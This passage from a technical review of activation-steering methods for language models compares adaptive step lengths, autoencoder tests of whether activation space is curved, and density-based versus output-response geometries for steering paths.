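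Raval and colleagues found that the adaptive step length was useful in some cases. For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, inputs further from their target activation tended to get longer steps, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For accepting correction, the multiple-choice behaviour on which the method did worse in Llama, the correlation was −0.42. They suggest checking this correlation before choosing a method.

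Their direct evidence that activation space is curved is weaker. They trained autoencoders on the activations and divided the length of the shortest path between two points, measured after decoding, by the straight-line distance between the points' codes. Ratios above 1 were common. But even a flat space would give a ratio of 2 if the decoder doubled every distance, so a high ratio alone doesn't show curvature.

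### Geometry from activations or from the response

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all these choices as ways to measure the length of a path through activation space, with steering following the shortest path. In the notation used for G, the three matrices that define length are:

| Source of the geometry | Matrix at activation x |
|---|---|
| None (straight steering) | I |
| Density of natural activations | I / (αp(x) + β) |
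| Response of the model | JᵀMJ + εI |

Here p(x) is high where natural activations are common, J is the Jacobian from the activation to the output probabilities, and M measures distance between outputs. The constants α, β and ε are positive.

The density version makes paths longer where natural activations are rare. At any single activation it is a multiple of the identity, so small steps of equal size count the same in every direction. It therefore can't represent the uneven sensitivity that makes two errors of equal size differ in their effect on behaviour. The response version can, and it is close to the pullback Fisher metric used for steering with few side effects. The main difference is that Wurgaft and colleagues merge all tokens outside the task into one category. A step that only shifts probability among those tokens therefore adds nothing to the path's length, apart from the small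 term εI.

They argue that the two geometries lead to roughly the same paths, because the paths they optimised for the output resembled the curve through natural activations. The match was partial, especially for ages. They also searched only within the 32 directions in which the task's activations varied most, which kept the optimised paths near natural activations. The straight lines could also follow those directions but matched the curve less well, so the restricted search doesn't explain the whole result.

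The two geometries should disagree most where activations vary in ways the model doesn't use. Using a date probe, Fadnavis and colleagues found directions that held the day of the year but hardly affected the answers. A curve fitted to activations in those directions could run smoothly from January to December without changing any answer. A path derived from the response would avoid that failure, but it could reach the right output through activations that no text produces.
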